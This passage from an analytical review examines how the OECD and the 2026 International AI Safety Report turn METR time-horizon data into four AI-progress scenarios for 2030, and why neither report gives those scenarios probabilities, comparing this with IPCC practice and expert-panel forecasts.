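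The wider review offsets some of this. The OECD tries to include people in its Expert Group who disagree about AI and come from different countries and fields, such as healthcare, education, defence and philosophy. The group's co-chairs in June 2024 were Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery (OECD, 2024). Delegations from nine countries, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, also commented on the OECD paper.

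But Russell was both an interviewee and a reviewer. The Expert Group had also discussed the International AI Safety Report at a meeting in November 2024, according to the OECD (2025), before work on the scenarios began. Hobbs and colleagues don't say what the reviewers criticized or what changed as a result, so it is difficult to know how much the review corrected.

The OECD paper gives reasons for and against every scenario and cites the research behind most of them. This is a better safeguard, because anyone who distrusts the interviewees can check that research. Section 1.3 would have been easier to scrutinise if Bengio and colleagues had kept even a short version of those arguments.

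## How are the scenarios turned into task-length curves?

The OECD team started each curve from METR's measurements of the tasks AI could complete in 2025. They chose each curve's growth rate to match its scenario, so the curves illustrate the scenarios but aren't evidence for any of them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 170 tasks, most of them in software and AI research. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

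The researchers timed more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals. They set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. They estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and software scored every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

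p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives a shorter horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.83. On that curve, it would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. This decline is more gradual than the 2026 Report suggests. The Report states that models with 50% success at 2.5 hours fall below 25% at four hours, but a curve through its own 50% and 80% figures would give about 40% at four hours.

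An AI with a 50% horizon of a given length may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

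Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Both the OECD paper and the 2026 Report use this doubling time of about seven months.

### The OECD's four rules

Hobbs and colleagues give each scenario one rule, which they apply to the horizon AI had reached in 2025.

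- In "progress stalls", the horizon doubles once and then stays there.
- In "progress slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- In "progress continues", every doubling takes the same time.
- In "progress accelerates", each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after time t is H × 2^(t/d), where H is the starting horizon and d is the first doubling time. This formula follows from the paper's rules but does not appear in the paper.

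If progress slows, the first doubling takes d, the second 1.3d and the third 1.69d, so n doublings take d(1.3ⁿ − 1)/0.3 in total. Solving for n and multiplying H by 2ⁿ gives:

horizon = H(1 + 0.3t/d)^2.64

The horizon follows a power law with exponent log 2 divided by log 1.3, so it never stops growing but falls further and further behind the exponential curve.

If progress accelerates, n doublings take d(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1, and the same steps give:

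horizon = H(1 − 0.1t/d)^−6.6

These doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 10d. For software, 10d is 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in about September 2031.

The software curves start from GPT-5's 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. (The annex also gives 217 minutes, apparently a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes.) Hobbs and colleagues don't state a starting date, but counting 56 months, from about November 2025 to mid-2030, reproduces their results. The table lists the lengths in hours of human work.

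| Scenario | Doublings by mid-2030 | Horizon at 50% success | Published figure (50%) | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours | 52 minutes |
| Slows | 4.7 | 58 hours | 2 days | 11 hours |
| Continues | 8 | 585 hours | 24 days | 111 hours |
| Accelerates | 15.3 | 91,000 hours | Over 1 month | 17,000 hours |

The published figures are rounded down. The 91,000 hours in the last row would be about 45 years of full-time work, which explains why Hobbs and colleagues stop at a month. They assume the time horizon is no longer a useful measure of ability beyond that point.

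The "progress stalls" rule allows more improvement than the scenario's description, in which AI barely changes after 2025. METR measured a task length above the rule's plateau for Claude Opus 4.6 in the month the paper came out.

The scenario descriptions give horizons at 50% success, but the paper's only chart of the four curves uses 80%. So the scenario with the 24-day horizon reaches less than five days on the chart by mid-2030.

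### Days of 24 hours

METR counts the hours a person spends working. Hobbs and colleagues convert these into 24-hour days and months of 43,830 minutes, an average calendar month including nights and weekends. The "24 days" in "progress continues" are therefore about 585 hours of work, or 73 eight-hour days. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, so the projection equals three and a half months of full-time work. An official who read "24 days" as about three and a half weeks at the office would assume fewer than 140 hours, less than a quarter of the actual figure. The "2 days" in "progress slows" are also more than a full working week.

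The unit also determines when a curve reaches the one-month limit. On the "progress continues" curve, software tasks reach 167 hours in mid-2029, the same date as Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for one-month AI. They reach the OECD's month, 730 hours, only in September 2030. If Hobbs and colleagues had used working months, they would have had to report "over a month" for software in both of the faster scenarios, and the figures would not have distinguished the two. A slightly earlier start would have had the same effect, since counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives 32 days of 24 hours.

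Neither horizon quite matches the written scenario, in which AI completes roughly month-long tasks with high reliability. At 50% success, the curve gives three and a half working months, but 50% is not high reliability. At 80% success, it gives 111 hours, or two-thirds of a working month. If high reliability means more than 80%, the written scenario is more optimistic than the curve.

Bengio and colleagues don't define a day either when they project tasks lasting "several days by 2030" at 80% success. This trend reaches 64 hours in early 2030, which is eight working days or 2.7 days of 24 hours, so "several days" fits either definition. But by the end of 2030, the horizon would be 190 hours, which is more than a working month. The projected horizon therefore differs threefold depending on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of the year.

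The 2026 Report's summary box projects tasks of "multiple days" but omits the success rate, which is 80%. The omission matters because at 50% success, the same trend would lengthen the horizon from 2.5 hours at the end of 2025 to 320 hours by early 2030, or almost two months of work.

### The other six domains

Hobbs and colleagues applied the same rules to six other domains, using horizons and doubling times from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The last four columns of the table show their figures for mid-2030, again at 50% success and in 24-hour days.

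| Domain | Starting horizon (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 741 | 2.5 | 1 day | Over 1 month | 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Competition mathematics | 119 | 2.9 | 3 hours | 17 days | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 | 7 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over 1 month |
| Driving without human intervention | 93 | 20 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
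| Using a computer | 1.8 | 4 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 | 5 | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over 1 month |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 | 6 | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over 1 month |

Most of these figures fit a longer period of about 64 months from March 2025, the date of METR's computer-use data. In mathematics, for instance, the "progress slows" formula gives 17.7 days after 64 months but 13 after 56. Two entries look like mistakes. The "1 month" for science is probably missing the word "over", because even the slower scenario gives more than a month. For websites, the "progress slows" formula gives more than two and a half hours, not the one hour listed.

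Task lengths for driving hardly differ between the two fastest scenarios. With a doubling time of 20 months, only about three doublings fit into the period, so a 10% speed-up has little time to build up. The formulas give roughly 14 hours with a constant doubling time and 20 hours with acceleration, and the paper lists both as one day.

Science questions have the opposite problem. At one doubling every 2.5 months, their horizon would double more than 25 times and reach about 70,000 years of uninterrupted work, even without acceleration. With acceleration, the formula has no answer for five of the seven domains, because their horizons become infinite before mid-2030. The science horizon becomes infinite in 2027, and even the robot arm's does in March 2030. The label "over 1 month" hides these results because it can refer to a horizon of five weeks or an infinite one.

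It is also unclear what a month-long science question would be. METR counts a task as long only if a person can't split it into independent pieces, so solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row is still a one-hour task. By that standard, driving for a day without help may be closer to many short drives than to one long task. It requires reliability, but not the sustained planning that a month-long software project does.

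The starting horizons are also less reliable outside software. Kwa and colleagues timed people on most of their tasks, but METR had to estimate many of the human times when it extended the method to other domains. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes predicting human times from AI performance, criticises these estimates for relying on strong assumptions about how each benchmark's tasks work. A technical fix could also change a horizon abruptly. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined, so more accurate clicking alone might let AI complete much longer tasks.

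### How much depends on the 10%

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary" and test other values. They write that the "progress accelerates" scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster. With no acceleration, it could still arrive by 2037.

They don't say what task length marks its arrival, but it can't be one month, because the software curve with no acceleration reaches a month in 2030. Their dates fit a threshold of about 20 doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase in the horizon. Starting from 26 minutes at 80% success, that would be a task that takes more than 50 years of nonstop work. The sensitivity test therefore relies on task lengths far longer than those for which the paper considers the measure useful.

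A one-month threshold gives a much narrower range of dates. The table compares the two for software tasks at 50% success.

| Reduction in each doubling time | Horizon reaches one month (43,830 minutes) | OECD's date for the scenario | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | September 2030 | 2037 | Never |
| 3% | Early 2030 | 2034 | 2045 |
| 10% | Early 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 30% | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

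So the choice of acceleration matters much less for when AI can do month-long software tasks than for when it might surpass people at nearly everything. A government planning for AI that can do month-long software tasks could use any of the lower three rates and be wrong by less than two years.

Past data aren't enough to determine which rate to use. METR compared several fits to horizons from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential matched them much better than a hyperbola. A hyperbola reaches infinity in a finite time, as the OECD's accelerating curve does. METR also saw no sign of the slowdown that would justify the "progress slows" rule. But a small acceleration is hard to detect early, because after two doublings at 10% acceleration, software would be less than a month ahead of the constant trend.

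A January 2026 note on the method's limits, written by one of the original study's main authors, discusses the same difficulty (METR (2026)). The author finds it plausible that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon. But there is little data on how quickly that growth would accelerate. In the AI Futures timelines model, another forecast that depends on time horizons, changing this one assumption moves the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

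### Criticisms of the metric

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning succeeds best on automatically scored work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. METR replies that AI has improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks, so the trend may hold even if the horizon on real work is shorter. This is reasonable for work like the messier tasks, but it is weaker evidence about month-long projects, because most of those require people to work together and every METR task is self-contained.

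The people METR timed were also new to each task. When METR tried the method on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and AI succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted. If the same ratio applied in 2030, the 585 hours in "progress continues" would be 33 to 117 hours of work for an experienced insider. The gap would probably be smaller for long projects, since a newcomer has time to learn.

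METR's task collection includes few long tasks. The original version had 14 that take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision published in January, expanded the collection to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task takes more than 30 hours, so the projection of 585 hours is almost 20 times as long as anything METR has tested. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

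The error bars are also wide. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 had a 95% confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes, which would put the "progress continues" figure between 12 and 50 days. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though the later model was obviously more capable. METR agrees that small differences between models mean little, but argues that the slope is more trustworthy because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the estimates for all models together.

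That defence works well for the starting horizon. At a doubling time of seven months, an error of a factor of two moves every date on the "progress continues" curve by only seven months. An error in the doubling time matters far more because it compounds. At the ends of Kwa and colleagues' interval, a doubling time of 166 days leads to tasks of 117 days of work by mid-2030, while one of 240 days leads to tasks of 13 days.

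The January revision also changed the slope. METR raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this mainly to the new mix of tasks and thinks the larger task collection is better overall.

Hobbs and colleagues had finished gathering evidence by then, but the new numbers would have changed their results substantially. With a starting point of 214 minutes and a doubling time of 131 days, "progress continues" would give 3.4 years of round-the-clock work by mid-2030 instead of 24 days. Even "progress slows" would give about ten days. The result of "continuing at the current rate" depends on which rate is used, because the rate since 2019 and the rate since 2023 lead to results about 50 times apart.

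Some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, but METR can't measure such high success rates reliably. In its January note, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, although those two aren't fully independent because both come from the same fitted curve.

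The fitted curve can also distort the horizon estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

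In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made the curves too shallow and so inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. The human times may contain errors too, since METR estimates that one person's time on a task can easily be three times too long or too short. Allowing for these errors might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If the doubling time stayed at seven months, a 30% reduction would delay the OECD's curve by less than four months.

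Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal doublings represent equal progress. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks, allowing a curved relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI, rather than a straight line. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily for longer tasks. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

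This matters for the faster trends that would push the OECD's curves up. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes on METR's revised tasks, so some of the rapid growth since then came in the range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a forecaster who extends the doubling time since 2023 to month-long tasks assumes that horizons will keep growing at a rate that was set partly in that range.

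## Why does the report give no probabilities for the scenarios?

The OECD team considered AI's future too uncertain for probabilities, and the 2026 Report found little agreement among experts about which path was most likely. These are good reasons to avoid precise numbers, but weaker reasons to leave out likelihood altogether. The experts the OECD consulted leaned towards the two middle scenarios, but section 1.3 doesn't mention this.

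### What the consulted experts expected

Hobbs and colleagues state in their introduction that they assign no probabilities because AI's future is uncertain. Their experts had low confidence in predicting when particular abilities would appear and disagreed widely. They also worried about "unknown unknowns", developments that nobody had thought to include.

Assigning probabilities would also have been technically difficult, because they must add up to 100% and the four scenarios don't cover every possible future. The team would first have had to draw boundaries between the scenarios, or ask which of the four the world of 2030 would most resemble.

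The OECD paper does give some information about likelihood. When the team asked experts what performance they expected in 2030, the answers matched the "progress slows" and "progress continues" scenarios. All the experts considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. For some, that range included "progress accelerates" or even superintelligence by 2030. Some considered a halt plausible, and others doubted that AI would match people even over several decades.

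This is weak evidence, because the OECD interviewed only nine people, most of whom also advised on the 2026 Report, and the interviewees described levels of performance instead of giving odds. But it is the only ranking of the scenarios that the project produced. Bengio and colleagues left it out of their summary, which describes all four scenarios as plausible. Neither team says how likely a scenario must be to count as plausible, so the word could cover both a 2% chance and a 40% chance.

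The experts' leaning is compatible with the finding of little consensus, because the two middle scenarios involve very different capabilities. On the OECD's software curves, AI can complete tasks about ten times as long by mid-2030 if progress continues as it can if progress slows. Experts could agree that one of these two scenarios was the most likely and still disagree widely about what AI would be able to do.

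The 2026 Report does give some probabilities. Section 1.3 includes forecasters' 20% and 8% chances of a sharp acceleration, as well as even odds that AI will reach a certain score on a mathematics test. These numbers all come from other people's surveys. Odds for the OECD's scenarios would have had to be produced or commissioned for the Report.

### Arguments for leaving the scenarios unweighted

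The main argument is that AI's future involves deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the odds and may not know all the possible outcomes. Nobody can rerun the years from 2025 to 2030 thousands of times to see how often AI progress stalls, the way a casino can spin a roulette wheel to calculate its odds. The UK government makes this argument for its own scenarios and adds that more data or probability calculations can't resolve such uncertainty.

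More data can reduce the uncertainty without removing it. For instance, another year of rapid improvement would make an immediate stall less likely, and most experts would change their estimates accordingly.

A better argument for leaving out probabilities is that they would suggest false precision. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of artificial general intelligence (AGI) forecasts from five kinds of expert, concludes that no group seems especially reliable and that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years. If the 2026 Report had given "progress accelerates" a 15% chance, officials might have treated the number as a measurement, even if the writers had almost as much reason to choose 5% or 30%.

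Leaving out probabilities may also encourage governments to prepare for several scenarios. A government that saw a 60% probability beside one scenario might plan for that one and neglect the rest. Bengio and colleagues consider contingency planning across several scenarios essential, and they want policymakers to avoid both underestimating new abilities and overreacting to advances that turn out to have little practical use.

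Finally, unweighted scenarios are easier for many governments to accept. Countries that want to build AI quickly and countries that want to restrict it can both use the same list, but they might argue over probabilities. Neither team gives this as a reason, and it applies less to the 2026 Report than to a document that governments must approve. The countries' nominees had no veto, so the writers could have published probabilities despite their objections.

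### When the odds change a decision

Because the 2026 Report gives no probabilities, readers have to supply their own, and many will assume that the listed options are equally likely. The result then depends on which part of the report they read. Section 1.3 lists four scenarios, so the two pessimistic ones would get a combined 50%. The executive summary merges those two into one of three possibilities, so they would get 33%.

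The lack of probabilities matters when a policy is worth its cost only in some scenarios. Suppose a government is considering a £1 billion programme to retrain office workers. The programme would save nothing if AI progress stalls, £0.5 billion if it slows, £2 billion if it continues and £4 billion if it accelerates. (These figures are invented.) To calculate the expected saving, the government would have to multiply each saving by the probability of its scenario and add the results.

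| Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Expected saving | Worth £1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% | £0.95 billion | No |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | £1.63 billion | Yes |
| 5% | 25% | 50% | 20% | £1.93 billion | Yes |

The first and third rows both put 75% on the two middle scenarios, as the OECD's experts might have done, but they lead to opposite decisions. An official who assumed equal odds would approve the programme without realising that the decision depended on that assumption.

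Other policies are worth adopting whatever the odds. Suppose a team that tests new AI systems for the government costs £20 million a year. If progress stalls, the team saves £30 million by stopping departments from buying unreliable software. It saves £60 million if progress slows, £200 million if it continues and £500 million if it accelerates. The team saves more than it costs in every scenario, so the government should hire it even without knowing the odds. But the odds could affect how large the team should be. If a second £20 million would save only £5 million more in a stall, expanding the team would be worthwhile only if faster progress were likely enough.

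Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under minimax regret, for example, the government chooses the option whose worst mistake would be least costly. Paying for the retraining programme would waste £1 billion if progress stalled, while not paying would lose a net £3 billion if progress accelerated, so the rule favours retraining. But that result depends entirely on the most extreme scenarios on the list, so whoever chooses the scenarios strongly influences the decision. A government that considered acceleration almost impossible would have good reason to reject the result.

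### The climate precedent

Climate scientists also argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It assigned them no probabilities and treated them all as equally sound. In 2001, the IPCC combined these scenarios with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

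Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that May. He argued that policymakers could not judge how serious the threat was without knowing whether warming near the top of the range was likely or very unlikely. He also argued that if the experts declined to estimate the odds, people who knew less would do it.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped create the scenarios, replied in *Nature* in July. They argued that probabilities in natural science come from repeated observations, which don't exist for the future of a society. Emissions depend on what people choose to do, and population, technology and economic growth influence one another. Any probabilities would therefore be subjective, and policymakers might put too much confidence in them.

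Other researchers supplied odds that same summer. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a 90% probability range of 1.7 to 4.9°C in *Science*, calculated by treating the emissions scenarios as equally likely. Schneider had predicted roughly this, although Wigley and Raper were climate experts and were open about their assumption.

The same argument arose over RCP8.5, the highest of four emissions pathways that climate researchers adopted around 2011. The name refers to 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. The pathway's creators had placed it near the top of the range in published research, but none of the four had an official probability. Many later studies described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies.

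Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this practice in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and that existing policies would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, well below the warming under RCP8.5. They wanted researchers to state how likely their scenarios were. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year because it came within 1% of total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 and remained useful for planning up to mid-century. In 2021, the IPCC still gave no probabilities for its scenarios as a set, but it described the likelihood of the highest-emission ones as low.

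The OECD's scenarios could cause a similar misunderstanding. "Progress continues", for instance, sounds like business as usual. A note that experts' expectations fell between this scenario and the slower one would discourage readers from treating "Progress continues" as the default. As the IPCC showed in 2021, a report can comment on a scenario's likelihood without giving a percentage.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection also applies less strongly to AI in 2030 than to emissions in 2100. Companies have already ordered many of the chips and started building many of the data centres that they will use in 2030. Researchers can also test forecasters on next year's events, which gives some indication of whose longer forecasts to trust. But climate scientists can use well-tested physics to work out the warming from a given level of emissions, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory linking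 computing power to useful abilities.

### What an expert panel forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute does ask experts for numerical forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel, LEAP, which began in June 2025 and is due to run monthly surveys for at least three years. Bengio and colleagues took their mathematics forecast from the institute's work, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the 2026 Report, co-wrote the LEAP paper.

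The panel had 339 experts when the institute published its first results in November 2025. It includes computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The institute chose them for reasons such as having published frequently cited research or worked on leading models. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. The institute pays participants and awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward people for reporting what they believe.

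The institute's lists for the four expert groups contained about 4,000 people, of whom 280 (7%) had completed at least one survey. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to join, which would skew the sample. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the results to match the wider group's known characteristics. This didn't change the main conclusions, but it can't correct for differences in opinion that the researchers didn't measure.

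In the first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer by itself and writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. On average, experts gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, leaving about 49% for moderate progress. Experts disagreed considerably about the rapid scenario. The middle half gave it between 10% and 30%, and one panellist called it "unhinged".

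As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out, these percentages are forecasts of what share of panellists will choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that has occurred. Murphy and colleagues originally misreported them as the chances of each scenario, and the institute later corrected its wording. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose rapid progress.

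The pseudonymous writer titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that the difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expert should then forecast that about 36% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). Under the same assumptions, an expert who forecast a share of 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

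The true average could fall between these figures or outside them, because some experts probably answered the simpler question by mistake. The scenario descriptions are three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster has admitted misreading the question.

The institute used the complicated wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and it needed something it could count to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, the paper's senior author, also argues that the question separates an expert's own stubborn opinion from what the rest of the panel will conclude. But titotal replies that readers can't tell from a single number whether an expert doubts that AI will progress rapidly or doubts the panel's judgement. Asking experts for both their own probability and their forecast of the panel's future vote would solve the problem.

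The percentages don't apply directly to the OECD's scenarios either. LEAP's slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, which is well beyond "progress stalls". Yarrow Bouchard, who first raised the problem with the question, considers even this slow scenario far too optimistic for 2030. An expert who expected AI to stay at its 2025 level would have had to choose "slow", the nearest option, so the 28% covers both a stall and more substantial progress.

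### Forecasts that fit the scenarios better

The numbers from a later LEAP survey, conducted in April and May 2026, are easier to compare with the OECD's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks of at least eight hours with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028.

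On the OECD's curves, AI reaches an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks in spring 2028 if progress continues and in autumn 2029 if it slows. The superforecasters' median is therefore close to "progress continues", while the experts' median is close to "progress slows". This fits the expectations of the OECD's interviewees surprisingly well. The comparison is approximate because METR changed its tasks in January 2026, after the OECD had drawn its curves, and because a single task length can't represent a whole scenario.

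The same survey suggests that experts consider "progress accelerates" unlikely by 2030. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if AGI did arrive, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. That is hard to reconcile with a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030, which is another reason not to read the 23% as a probability.

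Forecasts like these can go out of date quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A panel that answers questions every month can update its forecasts, but the International AI Safety Report comes out about once a year, so any probabilities in it could be badly out of date before the next edition.

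Another option is to forecast the consequences of a scenario without estimating its likelihood. Tetlock and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public to forecast AI's effect on the US economy, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5% overall, compared with usual medium-run forecasts of 2.0%. A government could combine the forecasts for each scenario with its own odds, as in the retraining example, and see how much its decision depended on those odds.

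Numbers from a smaller group need more caution, because a median from five people looks as precise as one from 339. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote four scenarios for 2030 and then forecast specific events. Their workshop had around 20 participants, but only five or six answered the average question, and the organisers warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

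### What other official bodies do

Like the OECD, the UK government treats estimates of likelihood as outside the scope of its *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. The scenarios also assume no new action by the UK government, so that officials can test different policies against them. For example, a department might test how a planned regulation would perform if AI progress slowed, or if AI could do most office work.

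How the UK team selected its original scenarios in 2023 shows why treating the scenarios as equally likely would be a mistake. The team combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible futures. It removed the implausible or inconsistent ones, and experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13, rather than the five most likely. The 2026 set has two scenarios with slower progress, two with continued progress and one with a take-off, but this doesn't mean that the team gives a take-off a 20% chance.

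The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method and acknowledges that it left out some plausible futures. Its team excluded scenarios in which powerful AI models are freely available but cause no large-scale misuse, because it thought scenarios with misuse were more relevant to policy, not because it considered the others unlikely. Judging the probability of misuse by how many scenarios on such a list include it would therefore make misuse seem more likely than the team believes it is.

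The UK government also makes some predictions despite declining to estimate likelihoods. Its key findings include that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that a few companies will probably still dominate the most advanced AI in 2030. The first finding effectively rules out the OECD's "progress stalls" scenario, which another group of government advisers considered plausible, and neither group gives odds.

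The *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes further than the International AI Safety Report in judging where AI is heading. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. This is most worrying if progress continues or accelerates, because a long stall would give governments time to catch up.

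The panel also warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This is a good reason for governments to take cheap precautions that help in every scenario, even without knowing which one will happen. Expensive precautions are harder to justify this way because their value depends on how likely the faster scenarios are.

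## How has the treatment of future progress changed between editions?

The International AI Safety Report has never picked a most likely path for AI, but it has changed how it describes the possible paths. The first two editions give a range of speeds of progress, from slow to extremely rapid. The 2026 Report describes four states that AI might reach by 2030 and is the first edition to include numerical forecasts of AI's abilities in its section on future progress.

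The Interim Report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), was ready for a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government published the 2025 Report eight months later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues thought the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report, so their *First Key Update* (2025) covered new evidence on capabilities that October. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management in November. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page revised on 1 June 2026, lists only two such updates, and no later one seems to have appeared.

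| | Interim Report (May 2024) | 2025 Report (January 2025) | First Key Update (October 2025) | 2026 Report (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of future progress | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | None | From incremental or plateauing progress to rapid acceleration, with four scenarios |
| Training compute | 40 to 100 times the largest models of 2023 by the end of 2026 | About 100 times the largest models of 2023 by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030 | No projection | By 2030, 125 times (summary box, no baseline), about 3,000 times today's largest models (main text) or 10,000 times GPT-4 (supplement) |
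| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5- to 3-fold a year, or 3- to 20-fold by the end of 2026 | 3-fold a year, or about 27-fold by the end of 2026 | No projection | 2- to 6-fold a year |
| Bottlenecks | Data, chips, capital and local energy supply | The same four, plus the difficulty of moving data between chips | None | Mainly returns on investment, then data, energy and chips |
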